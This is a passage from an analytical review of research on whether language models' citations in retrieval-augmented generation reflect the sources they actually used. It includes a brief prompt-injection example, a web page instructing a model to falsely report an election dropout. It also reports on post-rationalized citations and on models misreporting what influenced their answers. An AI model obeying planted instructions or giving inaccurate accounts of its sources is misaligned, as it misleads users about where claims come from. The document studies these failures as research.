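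Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a table that has four corner legs and a fifth leg in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold the table up alone. When a person has two good reasons for a belief and either would have been enough to cause it, the belief is based on both, according to the entry.

The definitions above disagree about such cases. If evaluators extend counterfactual textual entailment to the context, the passage scores 0, because the same claim appears without it. Bondy describes an account that gives a similar result, since it bases a belief on a reason only if losing the reason would lead the person to revise the belief. Wallat and colleagues are more permissive, because a citation can meet their first requirement even if the model would have relied on memory after a change to the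 document. Causal grounding, as defined here, depends on whether the passage influenced the actual run. If the passage and memory both did, the claim comes from both.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish two meanings of "contribute". The text of a passage contributes if removing it changes the response, while the knowledge in it contributes if it helps the model reach the right answer, whether or not the model also has that knowledge in its weights. In their example, a documentation page correctly states that a command works in version 1 of the pandas library. If the model already knows this, removing the page may have almost no effect, even though the page supports the answer. An attribution score near zero can therefore mean that a passage is either irrelevant or redundant.

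To study this, they trained models further on one set of cybersecurity documents and then gave them questions with six passages each, three from that set and three from documents left out of the training. They tested whether four attribution methods could identify the passages whose content was also in the weights. The best accuracy was about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a serious limit on the methods, but the labels recorded which passages the models had trained on, not which ones they used for a given answer, and a model may well take its answer from a retrieved passage that it has also trained on.

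Trinh and colleagues conclude that a good method should score a passage the same way whether or not the model already knows its content. That makes sense if the goal is to keep useful evidence in view. It would be a flaw in a method meant to show where an answer came from, because a passage that had no effect on the answer would keep a high score.

### A passage that affected something else

A passage can also influence an answer without supplying the information the answer contains. It might lead the model to write "Germany's capital is Berlin" instead of "The capital of Germany is Berlin", or it might affect whether the model answers at all. Suppose a developer has instructed a model to decline when the passages look irrelevant, and the system retrieves a page about German cities that never mentions which one is the capital. The model may treat the page as relevant enough and answer "Berlin"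 from memory, whereas it would have declined without the page.

The page is then a cause of the answer, but the fact didn't come from it. Philosophers have met the same difficulty in causal accounts of what a belief is based on. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man sees Sylvia, is so startled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence for that belief.

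Causal grounding depends on why the model wrote "Berlin" rather than the name of another city. A passage that affected only the wording or the decision to answer did not affect which city the model named. Wallat and colleagues have the same point in mind when they require that information flow from the document to the claim.

Simple measures of influence can get these cases wrong. A measure based on loss may respond to a change in wording. Counterfactual textual entailment ignores wording but fails when the model declines to answer. "I don't know" doesn't entail that Berlin is the capital, so the page about German cities would count as a contributor. The influence measure in *ProvenAI* also includes changes in citations, so a document can count as influential even if the claim stays the same. A fairer comparison would replace the passage with one that looks equally relevant but contains different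 information.

### A misread passage

A claim can come from a passage that doesn't support it. Suppose an article reports that a minister denied she would resign, and the model writes that she will resign. The claim is causally grounded in the article, because the model wouldn't have made it without the article. But the citation is not faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because the article contradicts the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why the two types of attribution need different methods. A search for influence would find the sentence that the model misread, which a search for support might miss.

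They also show that the combination is useful. They had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and then judge whether its answers were correct. It judged them much better when it saw only the sentences that had most influenced an answer than when it saw the whole context. If those sentences don't support an answer, that is a reason to doubt it.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the system will retrieve, is similar. A web page might contain an instruction to report that a candidate has dropped out of an election. If the model complies, its claim comes from the page even though the page contains no evidence for it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their method ranked the injected text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

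A failed support check therefore doesn't show that a claim came from memory. If a model misreads its passages often enough, a pass can even be weak evidence that the claim didn't come from the context. In the example with well-known facts, suppose that only 80% of the claims from the context were supported, while the rate for recalled claims stayed at 90%. A pass would then lower the probability that a claim came from the context, from 60% to about 57%.

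### An instruction to use only the passages

Developers often instruct a model to answer only from the retrieved passages. This may well make the model rely on them more, so an auditor has reason to start with a higher prior that the answer came from the passage. But a support score can't confirm that the instruction worked. If the auditor started at 90%, a pass at the rates in the public-fact example would raise that only to about 90.5%.

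Training a model to answer from documents doesn't guarantee that its answers come from them. Command-R+ was trained this way, yet when Wallat and colleagues inserted a few words of its earlier answer into unrelated documents, it sometimes cited those documents.

The instruction could also lead a model to use the passages as a filter, producing a claim from memory and keeping it only if a passage agrees. The passage's content has some influence, because a conflicting passage would have blocked the claim. That is enough for causal grounding on a broad reading, but not if the information in the claim has to come from the passage, since the model had already recalled it. Operators would notice the difference when they replaced an outdated figure in a document. A model that reads the figure from the document would give the new one, while a model that uses the document as a filter might stop answering.

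## Supported answers that came from memory

The clearest real cases of supported answers from memory are in the 2022 experiments by Bohnet and colleagues. Some of their systems answered without any passage in the model's input, so we know the answers came from memory.

### Answers written before the search

The best of these systems used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM received a question and 64 sample questions with answers, but no documents. After PaLM answered, the system searched Wikipedia for the question and answer together, fetched 50 paragraphs, and cited the highest-ranked one that contained the answer. Human raters judged 55.6% of these answers supported, and AutoAIS, the automatic check described earlier, gave 53.9%. The best system that retrieved passages before answering scored 65.5% with the human raters.

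More than half of PaLM's answers therefore had support, although none was causally grounded in the paragraph cited for it.

The researchers also tried several ways of choosing a paragraph for the same PaLM answers:

| How the system chose the paragraph | Answers that human raters judged supported |
| --- | --- |
| Top result of a keyword search | 47.8% |
| Best of 50 keyword results that contained the answer | 49.1% |
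| Top result of a vector search | 49.4% |
| Best of 50 vector results that contained the answer | 55.6% |
| Vector result with the highest AutoAIS score | 59.0% |

Only the citations changed between rows, so the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer stayed at 49.5%. Differences of a point or two in the support score could be chance, but the rise from 47.8% to 59.0% is too large for that. A better search found better support for answers that were already written. An operator who saw only the support scores might think the model had started to rely more on its documents.

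Choosing passages by AutoAIS had a different effect on the best retrieve-first system. Its model wrote each answer from the chosen passage, so the answers changed too. Human-judged support rose from 65.5% to 71.4%, and exact matches from 41.1% to 53.3%.

Support scores can also rank systems misleadingly. Human raters assessed eight retrieve-first variants in the paper's detailed comparison. Four scored below PaLM's 55.6%, one as low as 26.0%, even though their models had passages to read and PaLM had none.

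These results show that support can be high, and can rise, without any causal grounding. They don't show how often a model answers from memory when it has passages, because PaLM answered without any. The support rate for a system like this would probably be higher today, since larger and newer models recall more. Bohnet and colleagues note that within the PaLM family, the share of Natural Questions items answered correctly from memory rose from 14.6% with 8 billion parameters to 39.6% with 540 billion.

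Developers still build systems that answer first and look for sources later. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, puts them at 18% of the methods that link generated text to external evidence. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. Human annotators found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of outputs cited afterwards, against 69% of those cited during writing. The paper recommends citing afterwards as the starting point for high-stakes uses. That may be good advice when readers mainly want something to check a claim against.

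A badly chosen scoring rule can even favour answers written without documents. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with no context scored 0.978 for "faithfulness", while answers written from retrieved passages scored 0.893 to 0.902. The scorer penalizes only claims that contradict the context, so it has no grounds to penalize any claim when the context is empty. The paper calls the result an artefact, and an entailment check would have failed the answers written without context.

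### Changing a number and asking again

Most RAG systems give the model its passages before it answers. Researchers then have to infer the origin of a claim from how the model behaves. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, do this by editing the passages:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages. The researchers look for a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
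2. They replace that number with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles.
3. The model answers the same question again from the edited passages.
4. If the new answer gives the false number, they count the claim as coming from the context. If it gives the original number, they count it as coming from memory.

The researchers exclude cases where the number also appears in the question, because the model could copy it from there. They also discard answers that give neither number. They usually discard answers that give both, but if the model reports the false number and objects that the source looks wrong, they count the answer as coming from the context.

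In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. In another, the edited passages gave 1967 as the release year of the first iPhone, and the model repeated that date.

The film example also shows how narrow the label is. Asked who played the character Snowman, the model correctly named Jerry Reed. It evidently didn't get the year from the passages, but it may well have got the actor's name from them.

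The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need longer answers, with five passages for each. Abbas and colleagues ran it on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and on one Llama model:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
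| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger models generally answered from memory more often, probably because they had more to recall. The differences between the three largest are less certain than the gap between them and the smallest. Size isn't the only factor, since the Llama model answered from memory more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size. None of these models is close to the current frontier, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for frontier models.

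The four largest models cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims counted as coming from memory, and for 93% to 98% of the claims from the context. A reader couldn't have used the presence of a citation to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

The test leaves out many claims. Only about 70% of the ASQA answers contained a number that the researchers could edit, and they discarded 19% to 24% of those cases as undecided. Far fewer answers had a suitable number on two other question sets, where Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4 of 89 and 3 of 124 decided cases. These are too few cases to say much about long explanations or lists.

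An earlier version of the test produced much higher rates because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that copied 2016 from the title would seem to be answering from memory. Correcting this and excluding numbers that appeared in the question lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for the Llama model. Any test of this kind will overcount answers from memory if it leaves the original fact in the input.

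The researchers also asked three people to label 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels. Where at least two of them agreed, their label matched the automatic one 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the majority labeled a claim as coming from memory when the automatic label was context. Most of these answers gave the passage's number along with an objection to it.

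### Support checkers on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues next tested whether support checkers could distinguish between claims from memory and claims from the context. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a checker gives a random claim from the context a higher support score than a random claim from memory. A DeBERTa NLI classifier scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models' claims, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Three other classifiers did little better, and the average over all four was 0.53.

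The labels carry some signal. On the same claims, a measure of how much the passages changed the model's prediction of the disputed number averaged 0.79.

The paper describes the checkers' failure as structural, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. This explains well why support checks fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't fit this experiment, where the checkers read edited passages that no longer contained the original number. A passage that dates the film to 1952 doesn't support an answer of 1977. A perfect checker would therefore have rejected the claims from memory and accepted most of the others, scoring close to 1.

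The classifiers scored near 0.5 because they missed the changed numbers. When checked against only the cited passage, Qwen2.5-7B's claims from memory had an average support score of 0.33, and its claims from the context averaged 0.21. Both are well below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the classifier also seems to have rejected many claims that repeated the passage accurately.

The experiment is therefore evidence that these classifiers check numbers poorly. It adds little to the previous section's argument, which concerns passages that do support the claim.

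### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

The substitution test makes the passages disagree with the model's memory. In ordinary use the two mostly agree, and a model may behave differently when they do. This is the method's main limitation, and it can make the measured rate too high or too low.

The test can overcount memory when a model that would normally use the passage rejects the edited one because it looks wrong. The measured rate did depend on how far the researchers moved a date:

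| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

All three tests used the same original passages and answers, so the number of original claims that came from memory can't have changed. How often the model accepted the edit did change. In an appendix, Abbas and colleagues say that the rate is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the test with the smallest change the best approximation of where the claims came from, since little would lead a model to reject a date that is only a few years off.

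*Task Matters* (2025) also reports that models rely on their memory more when a conflicting passage is less plausible. In *Memory vs. Context* (2026), all 31 models tested were more likely to give the false answer when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it than when they saw only a bare statement. The median increase in probability was 19 percentage points. Changing one number in a passage can leave other details that don't fit it, so models might answer from memory less often if the whole passage were rewritten.

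The test can also undercount answers from memory, because a model may be able to recall an answer and still follow a passage that contradicts it. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of 425 claims. After the edit, it followed the passages in 191 of those 220 cases, so the test counts those answers as coming from the context. But in the original run, the passages matched what the model could already recall, so it could have used either source or both. For these claims, the test shows that the model would follow the passage in a conflict, but not that it needed the passage when the two sources agreed.

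The 14-billion-parameter model clearly had its own answer available in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. In these cases, its output included the false number from the passages, the number from its memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The researchers attributed these cases to the context. Excluding them would have raised the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The prompt also affected the rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

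These rates are reasonable evidence that models sometimes ignore a passage and answer from memory, but they aren't estimates of how many ordinary supported answers come from memory. They also can't be compared with rates from planted-text experiments, such as the one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), because those experiments test which source a model cites.

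In some tests, models show very little resistance to false input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models by having them write text from structured data about Czech and Slovak topics. Changing the facts in the data lowered the ratings of the output by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The researchers chose local topics because models were less likely to know them, so a small effect isn't surprising. The measured effect was three to four times larger when a different language model rated the output.

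### Agents that search for their own guesses

Search agents choose their own queries, so memory can affect an answer before any passage arrives. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model analysed, more than half of the queries contained information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This share rose above 60% in the later rounds of a search. Even when a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the models used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

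The paper concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and then use search to confirm it. This would resemble the PaLM systems, except that nobody designed the agents to work that way. But a query based on a guess doesn't show that the final answer came from memory. A wrong guess can lead to a page with the right answer, and the model may then take the answer from the page.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer but left the search tool and the irrelevant or misleading documents in place. Without any tools, six models had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions within four attempts. With the restricted search, they solved only 6.2%. If the models had simply been reporting what they remembered, removing the documents shouldn't have mattered so much.

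One possible explanation is that the models kept a recalled answer only when they found a document that agreed with it, as in the filter example in the previous section. The misleading documents may also have led them to wrong answers. Either way, the documents influenced the final answers, even on questions the models could sometimes answer without them.

### Frontier models on scientific questions

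Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, attribute some answers by newer models to memory, but on weaker evidence. They entered a 2026 competition in answering scientific questions, where each question came with ten documents, some irrelevant. Two of their systems gave Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, selected extracts from the documents. One of the systems also filtered out weak extracts before the model answered and removed unsupported citations afterwards. For comparison, they gave the full documents to GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking.

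The organizers measured how closely each answer's wording matched a reference answer, using a score called ROUGE. Michaels and Johnson had another language model check what share of the claims the documents supported:

| System | ROUGE score | Claims supported by the ten documents | Claims supported by the cited documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma with extracts | 0.132 | 74% | 74% |
| Gemma with filtering and citation repair | 0.126 | 78% | 76% |
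| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.188 | 56% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.169 | 55% | 53% |

The two frontier models' answers matched the reference answers best but had the least support. Yet all of Claude's citations and about 90% of GPT-5.5's were to documents that the organizers had marked as relevant. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models identified the right documents but wrote their answers mostly from knowledge acquired in training, and say that manual checks of GPT-5.5's output suggested the same.

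That may be right, but low support alone doesn't establish it, since models also misread documents. The researchers didn't report a run without documents, which would have shown what the models could answer from memory. They also acknowledge that they used a single, uncalibrated judge.

Even if their explanation is correct, it mainly concerns claims that the documents didn't support. A supported answer from memory would be among the other 55% or so of claims, and the study has no evidence about where those came from.

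### Real documents and invented ones

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, offer some evidence on the other side. They took 100 documents about well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of each document, replacing its people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version consistent, so that events stayed in order and subtotals added up. They prompted the models to use only the document.

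A model that depended mainly on memory should do badly on the fictitious versions, because it can't have learned invented facts in training. The nine models in the study mostly did well, with overall accuracy on fictitious documents ranging from 66.4% to 92.3%, which was 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points lower than on the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy on both real (95.7%) and fictitious (92.3%) documents.

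The drop was larger on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the replacements, where all nine models did significantly worse with fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. When the document stated the answer outright, all nine still did worse, six of them significantly. Familiar content evidently helps models even on questions they could answer by reading.

The drop in accuracy can understate or overstate the share of answers that came from memory. A model may recall an answer about the real document but still be able to read the answer in the fictitious one, so its accuracy wouldn't change. Unfamiliar names might also make a document harder to follow, which could lower accuracy even if the model had been reading both versions.

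Tighidet and colleagues tested for direct copying from memory by checking whether wrong answers about fictitious documents matched the correct answers for the real ones. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers did. Invented names might have removed the cues that trigger recall, so the researchers repeated the test on four models with the real names left in and only the numbers and dates changed. The rate was still about 2% to 3%.

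This second test resembles the one in *Cited but Unused* but found much less reliance on memory. Part of the difference may come from the questions, many of which required a calculation, such as the number of years between two events. A model is less likely to have memorized the result of such a calculation than a film's release date. The two rates also have different denominators, only wrong answers for one and all decided claims for the other.

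The researchers say that the accuracy gap they found doesn't establish direct copying, and they conclude that copying isn't the main cause of the errors. But their check could detect copying only when it produced a wrong answer. On a real document, an answer recalled from memory would usually be correct and supported by the document, so this check couldn't detect it.

The study also included questions that the documents didn't answer, where the model should have said so. If models fall back on memory, we would expect them to refuse less often when the document is about something real. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct fit this prediction on the reasoning versions of these questions, doing 4.2 points better with fictitious documents, but OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of the same model trained to reason before answering, did 5.5 points worse with them. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that real documents make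 models more willing to answer without evidence, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

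## Whether a citation marks the source the model used

A model may cite a passage for reasons other than having taken its answer from it. Suppose three retrieved passages all say that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model might take the answer from the first and cite the third. The answer came from the context and the cited passage supports it, but the model didn't use that passage. If the first passage comes from an anonymous blog and the third from an encyclopedia, a reader will trust the answer more than its real source deserves.

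A model might also produce the answer from memory and then cite a passage that seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They tested for it by changing the passages in a way that shouldn't affect the citation and checking whether the citation changed.

### Planting words from the answer in another passage

The experiment tests the second of their two necessary conditions for a faithful citation, which is that adding irrelevant documents shouldn't change the citation if the answer stays the same. Researchers can check this by comparing two outputs. The first condition, which concerns changes to the information in the cited passage, is hard to test that way. If researchers change the passage to name Bonn and the model still answers "Berlin", it may have ignored the passage both times, or it may have used the passage the first time and its memory the second, which the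 condition allows.

Wallat and colleagues gave Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, 1,444 questions from Natural Questions and five Wikipedia passages for each question. The model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it will cite, then drafts an answer without citations, and finally writes the answer with citations. Even before the researchers changed anything, the model didn't always cite every passage it had selected for citation. It cited all of them for 820 questions but only some of them for 522.

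The experiment itself had four steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites passages for particular words in its answer.
2. The researchers copy a short cited span, typically about four tokens long, and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the span appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it. If the span doesn't appear, they discard the case.

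When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they ran the model again, it gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

The researchers planted words in three kinds of passage:

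| Passage that received the words | Tests | Span appeared again | Model cited the planted passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are out of the cases in which the span appeared again. The large gap between random passages and the other two kinds may come partly from the model's first stage, which could screen out a passage about Nixon before the model chooses its citations.

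### What the 57% counts

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Its conclusion says that up to 57% "of such insertions" result in post-rationalization, which is closer to what the experiment measured. The 57% is a share of 476 tests in which researchers had planted words to attract a citation. The experiment didn't assess the model's ordinary citations. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations remained in the second run, and both may have been faithful.

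The 57% is also the highest of three results. The 12% from the random variant best matches the second condition, because only that variant adds an irrelevant document. The other two alter passages that were already in the input and that the model had judged relevant or cited. For example, an article about the *Rocky* films with "Carl Weathers" added at the end is still relevant to the question of who played Apollo Creed.

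Wallat and colleagues also excluded about a third of the tests because the answer changed. This was reasonable, since a new statement may need a new citation. Measured against all the tests, the shares would be 9% for random passages and 39% for relevant but uncited ones. But the exclusions show how much a small edit can change the output, and they acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

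The researchers checked whether the planted passages might contain enough information to answer the question. When the model had cited a planted passage, they gave it that passage alone, and the original span appeared in 14% to 21% of the new answers. When they gave it only passages it had originally cited, the span appeared in roughly 30% to 40%. They had expected almost none in the first case and far more in the second. The difference suggests that most planted passages didn't contain the claim, but the low figure for the original passages shows that the check is noisy. The model may also have recalled some of the answers or taken the planted name as a hint.

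The experiment doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The original passages were still in the input, so the model could have read in one of them that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed and then also cited the Nixon passage. In that case, the answer would have come from the context and the mistake would be in the citation. Abbas and colleagues make a similar point when they compare these results with their own rates of 1.2% to 15.7%, obtained by changing a fact in the passages. They write that planting detects a citation attached without support, while their own test detects an answer produced without the context.

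Most of the planted citations should also fail a support check, because a speech by Nixon with a name at the end doesn't show who played Apollo Creed. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about supported citations. It is still relevant because a passage that supports a claim usually contains the same words as the claim. If matching words can lead a model to cite the wrong passage, they can also lead it to cite a supporting passage it never used, and a support check would accept that citation.

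### The same experiment with a control

A model might have cited an altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a control run, in which the planted words are missing and everything else is the same. They report the difference between the two runs:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | control)

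Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is far smaller than Command-R+. They took about 500 questions from each of four datasets and gave the model five passages per question. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence, the researchers took the four-word sequence with the most characters and appended it to another passage. After the model answered again, they found the sentence in the new answer most similar to the original and checked which passage it cited.

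The control works differently for each kind of passage:

- **A retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite.** The control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chooses its most probable next token, so it writes the original answer again. The researchers had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it.
- **A passage that the answer cited for another sentence.** If the evaluator counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers picked the passage for being cited. On Natural Questions, 58 of 69 answers cited the passage after planting, or 84%. All 69 had cited it before, so the attributable rate is −16 percentage points.
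- **A passage from another question.** The control rate isn't known in advance, because swapping in a foreign passage also changes the input. The researchers had to run the models again, and the foreign passage attracted a citation in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

In the second variant, planting words made the model cite the passage less often. Without a control, the 84% rate would look like strong evidence that planted words attract citations. This result doesn't explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found with the same kind of passage, because they counted only citations for the span they had planted. When Khan and Bhuyan also counted only citations for the matching sentence, they found attributable rates of 10.6% to 19.7%.

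Their main results come from the first variant. The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions (52 of 371), 9.1% on QAMPARI (29 of 319), 14.8% on HAGRID (64 of 433) and 2.9% on RAGTruth (25 of 864). They don't know why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth. Its answers are longer and its passages don't come from Wikipedia, and either difference could matter.

A control result of zero rules out that the model would have cited the passage with no change to the input, but not that any four extra words would have had some effect. Appending four unrelated words would have tested that. The foreign passages almost never attracted a citation on their own, which is some reassurance, but a passage on the right topic might attract one more easily.

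These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command-R+ with the same kind of passage. Command-R+ cited three passages per statement on average, so it could add the planted passage and keep the others, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original. The models also differ, and Khan and Bhuyan kept cases where the planted words didn't appear in the new answer. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences matters most.

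Khan and Bhuyan summarize their result by saying that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. This figure has the same problem as the 57%. About one citation in seven moved after they planted words, and fewer did on QAMPARI, but the original citations could be unfaithful more or less often than that. A citation that moved may have been faithful in the first run. One that stayed may have come from word matching all along, because the original passage often shares more words with the claim than the four the researchers planted elsewhere.

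### The planted words really are in the passage

One of the questions was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from his Wikipedia article that says so. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

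Khan and Bhuyan take this as a sign that the model matches words when it cites, but they concede another reading. The prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and the cartoon passage did contain the words after they were planted there, so citing it could count as following that instruction.

The Ledger example fits this second reading quite well. The plot summary already mentions the Joker, and the planted fragment breaks off just where "Joker" would come next. A careful person would still cite the article about Ledger, because it states the whole claim. But the model may have considered the content of both passages and misjudged which one better supports the answer.

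The researchers suggest checking a sample of these cases by hand, which they haven't done. That would show how often the altered passage could pass as a source, though not which passage the model used. A more informative test might be to plant the same words in a sentence that denies the claim, such as "Heath Ledger plays the piano, but he never played the Joker." If the model still cited the passage for its answer, the citation would be harder to defend.

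Two details of the design leave further doubt. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, so a tendency to cite text in that position would raise the rates. For 186 of the 499 Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, and moving a citation to another part of the same article is a smaller error than moving it to an unrelated one. Shared documents can't be the main explanation for the high rate, because it was just as high on HAGRID, which has no such items.

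On either reading, four words were enough to move the citation without changing the answer. Its position therefore depended on where the words appeared, so a reader can't assume that it marks the source of the answer.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train many search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. The agent gets the full reward for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong passage. It might still learn to read its passages more carefully and therefore cite them better.

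Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers had all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the researchers could compare each agent with the model it came from. The table shows how often the citation moved to a planted passage that the answer hadn't cited:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
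| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent showed a detectable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch did better than the original model on some datasets and worse on others, but none of those differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, but only the 3-percentage-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

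The paper's conclusion that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing" in citation faithfulness is too strong, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 6.9-point improvement to a 4.2-point worsening. An improvement near 6.9 points would have halved the original model's rate.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The agents' citations could have been affected by reinforcement learning, by the retrieval data they were trained on, or by further training of any kind. The researchers turned off the agents' own searching so that every model saw the same passages. This made the comparison fairer but put the agents in an unfamiliar format, which may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model.

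*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that agents rewarded only for correct answers often reason unfaithfully even when the answer is right. To address this related problem, it adds rewards for reasoning that agrees with the retrieved information and for answers that agree with the reasoning. An agent could meet both requirements and still cite the wrong passage.

Rewarding citations directly doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and to deduct points for irrelevant citations. This should discourage an agent from citing everything it retrieved. But the reward still depends on support, so an agent that recalled the answer and then found the right documents to cite would earn as much as one that got the answer from them.

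Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test during training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. That would target the behavior they measured, but it might only teach a model to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage, without making it better at citing the passage it used.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to report whether a piece of information had changed their answer. For each question, they compared the model's answer with the information to four answers it gave without it. They labelled the information influential if the model gave the answer it suggested when the information was present and at most once in the four attempts without it. They labelled it non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it. They kept the model's reasoning and answer but rewrote the final line, which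 states what the answer relied on, to match the label.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B was no better than chance at saying whether a user's suggestion had influenced its answer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.49. Afterwards it scored 0.86. On passages that argued for a wrong answer to a science question, its score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. The untrained model had tended to credit the passage even when it would have given the same answer without it.

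Frontier models have this problem too. Zhou and colleagues also tested eleven of them on user suggestions, and none scored above 0.66. Nine credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference.

These results suggest that models can learn to report influence when training rewards it. The labels still can't show a passage's influence when the passage and the model's memory both contribute, because removing the passage doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues say that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer.

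### What triggers a citation inside one model

Planting experiments show when a citation moves but not what happens inside the model. To find out, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. (Heuss is also one of the researchers behind the Command-R+ experiment.)

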